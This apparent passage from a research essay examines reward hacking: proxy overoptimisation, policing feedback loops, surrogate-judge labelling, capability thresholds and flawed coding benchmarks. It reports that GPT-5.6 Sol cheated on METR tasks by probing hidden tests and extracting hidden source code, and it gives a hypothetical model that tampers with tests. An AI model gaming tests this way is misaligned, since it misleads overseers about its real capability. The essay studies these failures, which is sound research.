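The paper's claim that no other shape is possible for any bounded true reward is too strong. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom 40% of the ranking and for those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The average true reward then falls from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.33 at n = 3, rises to 0.95 at n = 50 and drops to 0.37 at n = 1,000. The four shapes do cover every case in which true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

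The paper's method for finding a safe n, HedgeTune, needs true scores for a sample of answers. It looks for the point at which extra pressure stops raising the true reward. For the KL-penalised policy derived earlier, the rate at which true reward changes with β is

$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{true}}] = \text{Cov}_{\pi}(r_{\text{true}}, r_{\text{proxy}})$.

More optimisation pressure therefore helps exactly as long as the true reward and the proxy stay positively correlated among the outputs the policy now produces.

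### When the correlation breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* explains reward hacking as the breakdown of a correlation between the proxy and the true objective that held under the base policy and made the proxy usable. In one example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the optimised cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moves freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

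The paper proves a bound on how much harm optimisation can do. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, σ and σ̃ the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards there, and ΔR and ΔR̃ the changes in their averages after optimisation. Then

$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde{R}}{\tilde{\sigma}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$, where $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] - 1$.

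The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the factor by which probabilities have grown, while KL divergence averages its logarithm. χ² therefore penalises a large increase in a rare output much more heavily. In the earlier example of ordinary, good and freak answers, the correlation is 0.986, and the bound works remarkably well:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
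|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.40 | at least +0.118 | +0.126 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 238 | at least +0.127 | +0.127 |
| 3 | 7.54 | 7,198 | at least −0.846 | −0.844 |

So distance predicts the damage here, given the right measure and the exact correlation. But a designer has to estimate the correlation, and a sample of 1,000 ordinary answers has a 90% chance of containing no freak answer. The proxy and the true reward would then agree on every answer in the sample, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the paper's recommended penalty, which is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, would be zero.

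For systems that act over many steps, the paper also compares two ways to measure distance, by the actions a policy takes and by the states it visits. Suppose a base policy gives a diabetic patient the full insulin dose half the time and a slightly smaller one otherwise, and the optimised policy gives the smaller dose 60% of the time to save money. At each step the two policies differ by only 0.02 nats. But after 1,000 doses, the patient will have had about 600 smaller ones instead of 500. If the shortfalls accumulate, the patient ends up in a state that the base policy would practically never reach. The paper proves that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

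Its simulations compare the two. The scores below are true rewards, in each simulator's own units, for χ² penalties.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

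The penalty on visits did best in all three, and for glucose it recovered most of the possible gain. But a penalty on states alone did worse in traffic (−2.18) than the penalty on actions. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't observe directly.

These three proxies also complicate the dispute over missing coverage. Designers wrote them by hand, so there were no training data for a policy to move away from. *Correlated Proxies* contrasts its problem, a misspecified reward, with the lack of coverage in offline reinforcement learning. The glucose proxy, for example, puts too much weight on the price of insulin. Yet the worst failures occurred in states that the base policy rarely visits, so distance from that policy's usual behaviour was still a useful warning.

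### A decline with no unfamiliar region

True reward can also rise and then fall when the proxy is equally wrong everywhere. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and any reward is a fixed direction across it.

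Suppose a warehouse robot packs parcels with frequency x and re-scans packed ones with frequency y, each between 0 and 1. Re-scanning wastes time, so the true reward is 2x − y, but the proxy reward is 2x + y. Starting from x = y = 0, the proxy rises fastest if the robot adds two units of packing for each unit of re-scanning. When x reaches 1, y is 0.5, the proxy is 2.5 and the true reward is 1.5. The robot can't pack any more, so it can raise the proxy only by re-scanning. When y reaches 1, the proxy has risen to 3 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

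The proxy overrates each re-scan by the same amount at the start and at the end. The true reward falls because the robot reaches a limit on useful work and has to change what it does. A rise and then a fall in true reward therefore doesn't by itself show that a system has left the region where its proxy was accurate.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping early. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it could be moving at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward's direction. The true reward could start to fall once that sum exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The designer should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. The robot's two rewards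 are 53° apart, so the threshold is 80% of the steepest rate. Re-scanning alone raises the proxy at 45% of that rate, so the robot stops at the limit with a true reward of 1.5.

The rule guards against the worst true reward within the angle θ, so it is cautious. If re-scanning were useful and the owner got 2x + 0.5y, a designer who still allowed for an angle of 53° would stop at 2.25, even though 2.5 was available.

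In tests on small simulated environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Karwowski and colleagues generated the rewards at random, so this figure isn't an estimate for real systems. Early stopping prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Its guarantee against these falls fails if θ, the assumed maximum angle between the proxy and true rewards, is smaller than the actual angle.

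### The legal model that stopped answering

The legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* started as Qwen3-8B. Its task was to answer yes-or-no legal questions, ending with a line that gave the answer. The proxy reward ignored that line and scored citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. The proxy reward rose while the true reward stayed flat.

The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, which wouldn't fit within the answer limit of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), so the model learned to write until it reached the limit. By the second half of training, the average response was about 250 tokens. On 320 test questions, the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

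The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so its average stayed near zero throughout. On the test questions, this scoring gives an average of 0.10 before training and 0.035 afterwards. A developer watching only this average would have seen little change, even though the model no longer performed its task.

The paper calls the strategy abstention and proves that never answering is an optimal response to a proxy that doesn't penalise it. But the model may not have learned to avoid answering, since the length limit would cut off any answer that came after a long enough essay. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but on only about 35 questions, so it's unclear whether its legal ability survived. The experiment used only one model and one training run.

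Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the KL divergence in the training log reached only 0.007 nats. That figure is probably an average per token, which would come to about one nat over 140 tokens, a modest but not tiny distance. If it covered whole answers, accuracy could have changed by at most about eight percentage points between those steps, although chance may explain part of the difference between that limit and the observed 17-point drop.

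The paper compares its result to the curves of Gao and colleagues, in which true reward rises before it falls, but accuracy in the paper never rose first. The correlation between proxy and true reward also stayed near zero during training, so this looks more like an immediate decline than a good proxy that later failed.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

When the proxy and the optimisation method are fixed, distance predicts damage well enough to be useful, as the best-of-n curve did up to 10 nats. But a distance that is safe for one proxy and method may not be safe if either changes. Distance also doesn't identify the cause of the damage, because missing data, errors in ordinary answers and a limit on useful work can all produce the same curve.

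A better test would hold distance fixed and change which proxy's errors the optimiser selects for. A researcher could train two proxies, A and B, on separate samples of comparisons from the same base policy, labelled by the same gold model. Each would then pick the best of 100 answers from the same pool, which puts both sets of picks 3.6 nats from the base policy. The researcher would score B's picks with both A and the gold model, and compare the results.

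Proxy A should overrate proxy B's picks about as much as its own if distance causes the damage, but should overrate its own far more if the search is finding A's particular errors. For example, if true quality and the two proxies' errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, A will overrate its own picks by 1.8 on average and B's by 0.

A and B might share errors, in which case A would overrate both sets. The researcher could then train A two more times, once with gold labels for some of B's picks added to its training data and once with the same number of gold labels for ordinary answers. If A lacked data on high-scoring answers, the labels for B's picks should remove most of the overestimate, and the labels for ordinary answers should remove much less of it. If neither helps, A's form probably can't represent the difference between these answers and good ones.

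Much of the material for this already exists. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* used a data set with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all scored by a gold model, and trained each of its proxies from four random seeds. But to detect errors that people make when labelling, the researcher would need careful human judgements of the selected answers instead of the gold model's scores.

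## Does retraining on fresh data close the gap?

Refitting a failing rule to new data works if the data contain the rule's mistakes along with the right answers. DAgger, for example, works because an expert labels the states that the learner reaches. Retraining can also settle on a stable model when people react to the rule, as Perdomo and colleagues proved for mild reactions, although that model may not be the best one. Retraining can fail when the system's own outputs determine which cases enter the data, when its mistakes are too rare to turn up in a sample, or when an opponent changes tactics after every repair.

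### Patrols that decide what the police record

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send officers. Residents report some new incidents, and officers discover others on patrol, but only where the software has sent them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

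If both areas have the same crime rate, A's share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely, so half the time one area or the other ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's share usually ends up within a few points of 60%. The new data then seem to confirm the old record, because an officer who spends 60% of days in A finds about 60% of the incidents there.

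When the crime rates differ, the urn exaggerates the difference. If a share x of the balls are red, and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit to each area, the next new ball is red with probability

$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$.

Suppose λ is 10% in A and 11% in B, so that A should get 47.6% of the patrols. If x is 50%, the next new ball is red with probability 47.6%, which pulls x down. But when x reaches 47.6%, that probability has fallen to 45.2%, so x keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol.

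The runaway can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and the numbers grow at their average rates, it takes about 14,000 new incidents, or more than 350 years of patrols, for A's share to fall to 40%. The runaway is faster when crime rates differ more or when the system discards old records. Both conditions applied in a simulation based on data from Oakland. It used estimates of 3.69 drug-use incidents a day in one area and 2.82 in another, and each record had a 1% chance of being deleted after every round. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all of them.

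Residents' reports help because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If the system weights them the same as discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A a share of 46.4% in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, close to the correct 47.6%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives 60%, while the correct share is 56.7%. They are right that reports alone don't remove the feedback, but little of it remains in these cases. The calculation assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to how many occur, wherever the patrols are.

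Ensign and colleagues' own fix is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the filter discards 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. It then keeps incidents at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × λ_A in A and 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_B in B, where λ is each area's crime rate, so the ratio of new records matches the ratio of crime rates. The police could apply this filter without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested it with a model of PredPol, a commercial system. Without the filter, the split of patrols varied wildly from one simulated year to the next. With it, the split stayed around the correct ratio but was still very noisy.

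The filter discards 82% of discoveries when patrols split 90 to 10 between two areas with equal crime. It also can't help with an area that no officer visits. And it corrects only for how often officers visit, not for how much of the crime they find gets recorded. If they recorded half the crimes they came across in A and all of those in B, the filtered data would make A look half as dangerous as it is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might stop working if recorded crime doesn't follow true crime.

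### Mistakes too rare to turn up in a sample

Expert reviews are expensive, so developers often train a language model on scores from an AI judge, which is another language model. Before training, they may ask experts to label a few outputs and use the labels to correct the judge. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs the experts should label.

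In their simplest model, a good output has a true reward of 0, and the judge scores it correctly. K bad outputs each have a true reward of −1, but the judge gives them a positive score. Suppose that score is 1 and the base policy writes a bad output 0.1% of the time. The judge is off by 2 points on each bad output, so its mean squared error on the base policy's outputs is only 0.001 × 2², or 0.004. Yet KL-penalised training raises the share of bad outputs to 13% at β = 5 and to 96% at β = 10.

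Now suppose there are 100 equally common bad outputs, and each expert label corrects the judge only on the labelled output. The table shows how much these labels help at β = 10.

| Bad outputs corrected | Average labels needed, sampling from the base policy | Average labels needed, sampling only bad outputs | Share of bad outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.7% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 95.6% |
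| 50 | 69,000 | 69 | 91.7% |
| 90 | 226,000 | 226 | 68.8% |
| 99 | 419,000 | 419 | 18.1% |
| 100 | 519,000 | 519 | almost none |

A thousand labels on fresh samples from the base policy do almost nothing to close the gap, and a single uncorrected output can make up at least 18% of what the model writes. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, in general, even the best way of choosing outputs to label needs a number of labels proportional to K ln K. Sampling from the base policy multiplies that number by about 1/ε, where ε is the base policy's share of bad outputs.

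The model pessimistically assumes that the judge learns nothing general from a label. If one labelled bad output were enough to correct the judge on all 100, 1,000 base-policy samples would have a 63% chance of including one.

### Labelling what optimisation might favour

To choose outputs better, Dandapanthula and colleagues first bound the harm that remains after the correction. Let h be the true reward, r the corrected judge and ρ the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for labelling. Regret here is measured on the true reward minus the KL penalty, and

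$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\; C \;\text{Var}_\rho(h-r)$.

The variance measures how far the corrected judge is from the truth on the kind of outputs experts labelled, ignoring any constant offset. The coverage factor C is the largest factor by which optimisation could multiply an output's probability relative to ρ, whether the policy is optimised for r, h or a weighted average of the two.

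The proof follows the reward as it changes gradually from r to h. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy optimised for (1 − t)r + th. The regret is exactly

$\beta\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\text{Var}_{\pi_t}(h-r)\,dt$.

Each variance in the integral is at most C times the variance under ρ, and the integral of 1 − t is a half. For the uncorrected judge in the example, with ρ equal to the base policy and β = 10, the variance is only 0.004 but C is 957. The bound is 19, which is loose, since the actual regret is 1.6. It still shows why a small error on ordinary samples gives little protection against regret.

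The developer can't calculate C without knowing the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within some limit of the current judge. For each output, they work out the highest probability it could get from optimising any reward within that limit. They rescale these probabilities to add up to one and call the result the envelope distribution, which has the smallest possible worst-case C.

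The envelope has a simple formula. If a policy optimised against the current judge gives an output probability s, the envelope's probability for it is proportional to

$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-\beta\sigma}}$,

where σ is the largest relative increase in the output's reward that the limit allows. To sample from the envelope, the developer trains a model against the uncorrected judge, draws outputs from it and keeps each one with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs. If βσ is 3, for example, the developer keeps about 98% of draws of an output with s = 0.001 but only 5.5% of draws of an output with s = 0.9. The labels then cover what the judge's errors would lead the model to write, with extra weight on its less common outputs.

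This can be impractical, since in one simulation with just five possible outputs, the developer would need about 240,000 draws for each one kept. The developer could instead train the model with a bonus for rare outputs, so it produces envelope samples directly. This worked in small simulations, but nobody has yet demonstrated it at scale on a language model. The developer also has to assume a limit on the judge's errors, and Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that one typically can't verify this assumption.

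### Invented vital signs and agreeable answers

One test of the method used a model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments. The judge scored the notes for completeness, including whether they documented vital signs, so it rewarded the model for inventing them. In one appointment, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The model's note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures, and the judge gave it full marks.

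GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for expert physicians and labelled eight notes drawn from either the base model or the envelope. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's scoring rules in response to those labels. The team then trained the note-writer three times against each corrected judge.

| After 128 training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
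| Judge corrected with base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope labels prevented the damage, but training against the judge they produced hardly improved the notes. The rules written from base-model labels also penalised invented vital signs in all three runs, but they only capped or reduced the score, while the rules written from envelope notes gave any invented figure the minimum score. Both methods had the same low rate of invention after 32 updates, so the weaker rules failed only under more optimisation pressure.

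The other experiment is cleaner but more artificial. A model answers 58 trivia questions, choosing each time between the correct answer and a wrong one the user has suggested. The judge rewards agreement with the user, and optimising against it at β = 4 raises the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on base-model answers, the optimised model is wrong 33.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% after 256 labels on envelope answers. Labelling both answers to every question takes about 450 draws from the envelope but more than 14,000 from the base model. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimised model exactly instead of training it, so the difference in error rates comes entirely from which answers received labels.

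### Repeated rounds of human feedback

The usual defence against reward hacking is to repeat RLHF. Developers train a model, collect fresh human comparisons of its latest outputs, refit the reward model and train again. The new comparisons cover the kinds of output that training has shifted the model towards, but each round requires another batch of comparisons and another training run.

In the clinical experiment, one round of retraining on fresh data did about as well as the envelope. When the labelled notes came from a model already trained against the uncorrected judge, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 when the labelled notes came from the base model. The two better methods had 17 of 24 labelled notes in common. In the trivia experiment, 256 labels on the optimised model's answers left an error rate of 4.8%,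 worse than the envelope's 2.1% but far better than 33.5%.

The envelope has a clearer advantage when the judge overrates several outputs to different degrees. In a simulation, the judge scored four bad outputs 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, the optimised model wrote the top-scoring one over 99% of the time, so labels on its outputs corrected the judge's score for that one and seldom covered the others. With 64 labels, labelling the optimised model's outputs removed little of the regret, while the envelope removed nearly all of it.

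But the simulation stopped after one round, and real developers can continue. If they correct the output scored 8 and retrain, the output scored 5 makes up about 96% of the new model's outputs and is easy to find. Once they correct that too, the next makes up about 49%, and the last about 5%. Four rounds of labelling would therefore very probably find all four, so the envelope mainly saves training runs here.

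Repeated feedback is less effective when the judge *underrates* good outputs. Training makes the model stop writing these outputs, so they disappear from the data and nobody corrects their scores. The envelope gives such outputs more weight. Developers could also keep labelling some of the base model's outputs in every round.

### Opponents who change tactics

In the simulation with four bad outputs, every correction left one fewer mistake to find. But an opponent can respond to a correction by switching tactics, and then the latest data cover only the tactic it has just abandoned.

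Suppose spammers can either misspell suspicious words or hide their text in an image. A filter trained on one trick catches 90% of the messages that use it and 20% of those that use the other. Each month the developers retrain the filter on the previous month's spam, and the spammers then test it and switch to the other trick. Each retrained filter would catch 90% of the previous month's spam, but it catches only 20% of the new messages.

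The developers could instead treat this as a game, and choose the filter that does best after the spammers have responded. If running both filters on every message would block too much genuine mail, they could assign each message to one filter at random. They would then catch 55% of spam whichever trick the spammers used. Keeping old spam in the training data may also help, because spammers then can't simply go back to an earlier trick. Neither method prepares the filter for a trick nobody has used yet.

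The Go program KataGo learned from games against successive versions of itself, so it was constantly retraining on fresh data. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that an adversary trained specifically to beat a superhuman version of KataGo won 97% of its games. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The strategy also worked against two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. KataGo's games against itself had evidently not prepared it for the positions the adversary created, even though a Go program is meant to withstand opponents.

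Image recognition has a longer history of attacks and repairs. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Ten years later, according to the same essay, one of the best defences could guarantee 77.8% accuracy on a standard test against very small changes. For changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see, the guarantee fell to 54.6%. Undefended classifiers reached 91% on unaltered pictures. There was also evidence that making a classifier resist one type of change can leave it more exposed to another, so a repair could make the next attack easier.

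*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* applies the same concern to human feedback, warning that a model in training might exploit errors in its reward model faster than people can correct them. Ordinary training doesn't plan as a spammer does, but the comparison holds to the extent that reward models have very many errors, or that correcting one error creates others. If the errors are few and corrections last, more rounds of feedback should eventually remove them.

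### Changing people while learning about them

Even without an opponent, a system that changes people's lives also changes the data it learns from. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what can be learned from such data about a wider population. For example, a navigation company might test a model on drivers in San Francisco, who change their routes in response to its predictions. The company then retrains the model on those journeys and wants to know how well it will work across the Bay Area.

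They bound how much worse the retrained model can be than the best available one. Part of the bound comes from having a limited sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Another part comes from people's reactions. After T rounds of training on n people, of whom at most m change in any one round, that part is proportional to

$\frac{g^{T-1}-1}{g-1}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/p}$.

Here p is at least 1 and depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. The factor g increases with how strongly people react and how sensitive the fitted model is to its data. If g is 0.5, the fraction never exceeds 2, however many rounds there are. If g is 1.5, it is about 8 after five rounds and 75 after ten. A bigger sample doesn't reduce this part of the bound if the same share of people react. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that changing a population trades off against learning from it.

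They therefore advise the designer to deploy the model fitted before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee, and to use the later data only to estimate how many people will react. But a tighter guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error. The agency that forecast prices, for example, would have reduced its error with every round of retraining if its forecasts hadn't also made prices more volatile.

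The guarantee doesn't favour retraining even here, because it must also hold for a population that reacts differently from the sample. In the worst case, drivers in San Francisco follow the predictions and make them come true, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. An agency with good reason to think both groups react alike can ignore the advice.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with German employment records. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and if the training works, people find jobs and the predictions turn out wrong. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in their records within 14 days. Given that rate, a retrained model's average loss in the population should exceed its loss on the training data by at most 0.3, with 95% confidence. Reactions account for 0.29 of this and the limited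 sample for 0.01. Since predicting a 50% chance for everybody gives a loss of 0.69, the guarantee is weak even when few people change. The example is also only an illustration, because the records don't include any predictions that job centres might have used.

In a simulation with another group, the guarantee weakened as the job centres gave training to more people. An agency could protect its data by ignoring the predictions for a randomly chosen group and recording what happens to them. But some people in that group would miss out on training that would have helped them find work.

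## Do more capable systems widen the gap to deployment?

When developers retrain a system, they often replace it with a more capable one. If the new system's stronger search finds more of a proxy's errors, its test results should predict its performance in use less accurately. The Proxy Compression Hypothesis implies that there will always be more errors to find. But a more capable model may also infer more accurately what its designers wanted, and they can use it to build a better evaluator.

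The example of the analyst who picks the highest-scoring option shows how these two effects work against each other. Suppose the options' true values have a standard deviation of 1. Searching harder means scoring more options, and a better evaluator makes smaller errors. The table shows how far, on average, the chosen option's score exceeds its true value.

| | 100 options | 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|
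| Errors with a standard deviation of 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With the same evaluator, searching a hundred times as many options widens the gap by about half. Shrinking the evaluator's errors by a quarter would be enough to cancel that increase. The larger search also finds a better option in both rows, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse result.

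Exploits can appear abruptly as systems become more capable, because a system may need a certain level of ability to carry one out. Suppose a coding model can either solve a task honestly or tamper with the tests, and training has taught it to do whichever is more likely to pass.

| Model | Chance that honest work passes | Chance that tampering passes | Tasks passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
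| Weak | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Strong | 95% | 80% | 95% | 95% |

The middling model is better than the weak one at working honestly, yet it solves no tasks. The strong model works honestly because that has become the more reliable way to pass the tests, but it would still tamper with them on any task too hard for it.

### Capability thresholds in simulated environments

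In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage under a faulty reward. They trained reinforcement learning agents in simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid, using nine faulty proxy rewards in all. They varied the size of the agent's neural network, the length of training, how finely the agent could adjust its actions and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. The agents are tiny by current standards, but the experiment is useful because the proxies stayed the same while capability changed.

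For five of the nine proxies, larger networks ended up with less true reward. In four of those five, three in traffic and one in the pandemic, behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. One traffic proxy, average speed, led self-driving cars to block the on-ramps in an earlier example. With that proxy, small networks let their cars merge, although this slowed the motorway slightly, and only larger networks blocked the ramp.

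The pandemic proxy counted health and economic effects but ignored political ones. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before intensive care units showed much sign of an outbreak, and so kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many people would prefer this policy, which counts as a failure only because the true reward included a political penalty for strict rules with no visible emergency.

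In the insulin task, the decline was gradual. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more, but they also used more insulin. Their treatment cost the patient more overall, at $1,350 for an emergency hospital visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin.

The other three capabilities gave weaker evidence in the same direction. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic without changing the proxy reward much. More virus testing, which gave the pandemic agent better information, slightly lowered its true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although enlarging only the network did not lower it under the same proxy.

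Greater capability sometimes helped. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earned them points. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

A designer would have had little warning of the abrupt changes. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even for agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by measuring how much their actions differed from a trusted agent's. Each detector they tabulated had, on at least one task, less than a 60% chance of ranking a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

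The experiment tests only half of the dispute because the proxies never changed. It shows that a stronger optimiser can do more harm with the same faulty reward, but it did not let the designers use a more capable system to improve that reward.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make it hard to measure how capable current language models are. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

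METR (2026) applied the test to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR defines cheating as any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

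| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The estimates differ so much because a time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 40% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. Only the last figure would put tasks of that length within the model's horizon.

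All three estimates come from the same attempts, so the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours comes entirely from how cheating is counted. This difference measures a gap between score and ability, because an automatic scorer that missed the cheating would have credited the model with the longer horizon. The measure is approximate, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the cheating attempts is no better, because it leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and if the model cheated mainly where it was stuck, the remaining tasks are the ones it found easier.

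METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

An earlier model may have had a much smaller gap. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rules and 13 hours if exploits count, a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is shaky because Smith's article is labelled as AI-generated and the 270-hour figure is unreliable. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a difference between two models may not come from capability.

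### Training exposure and faulty tests

A coding benchmark can overstate or understate ability even if no model tries to cheat. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code as it was before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of two problems, which affect scores in opposite directions.

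Faulty tests mostly lower scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that wasn't in the problem description. Others checked for features that weren't in the description.

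Those 82 or so faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. When a model fails half the benchmark, the faulty problems can account for at most a third of its failures. By the time of the audit, the best score had reached 80.9%, so the faulty problems could account for most of the remaining failures. Faults that hardly mattered for weaker models can therefore dominate comparisons between stronger ones, even though the tests haven't changed.

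Models score higher on problems they saw in training. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on the software projects the problems come from. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorised. Each could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some of the problems.

Prior exposure can also let a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, equivalent to about six percentage points on the whole benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning drew on information about that parameter from a later version of the software, so its pass depended partly on memory.

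OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If both figures are right, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. *Separating signal from noise* reports that some tests barely check the requested feature, so models can pass them with incomplete work. Models can also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

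Training exposure seems to be a smaller problem on SWE-Bench Pro. In earlier checks, OpenAI found some cases, but no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word. Estimates of how many tasks are faulty vary with the reviewer's standard. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

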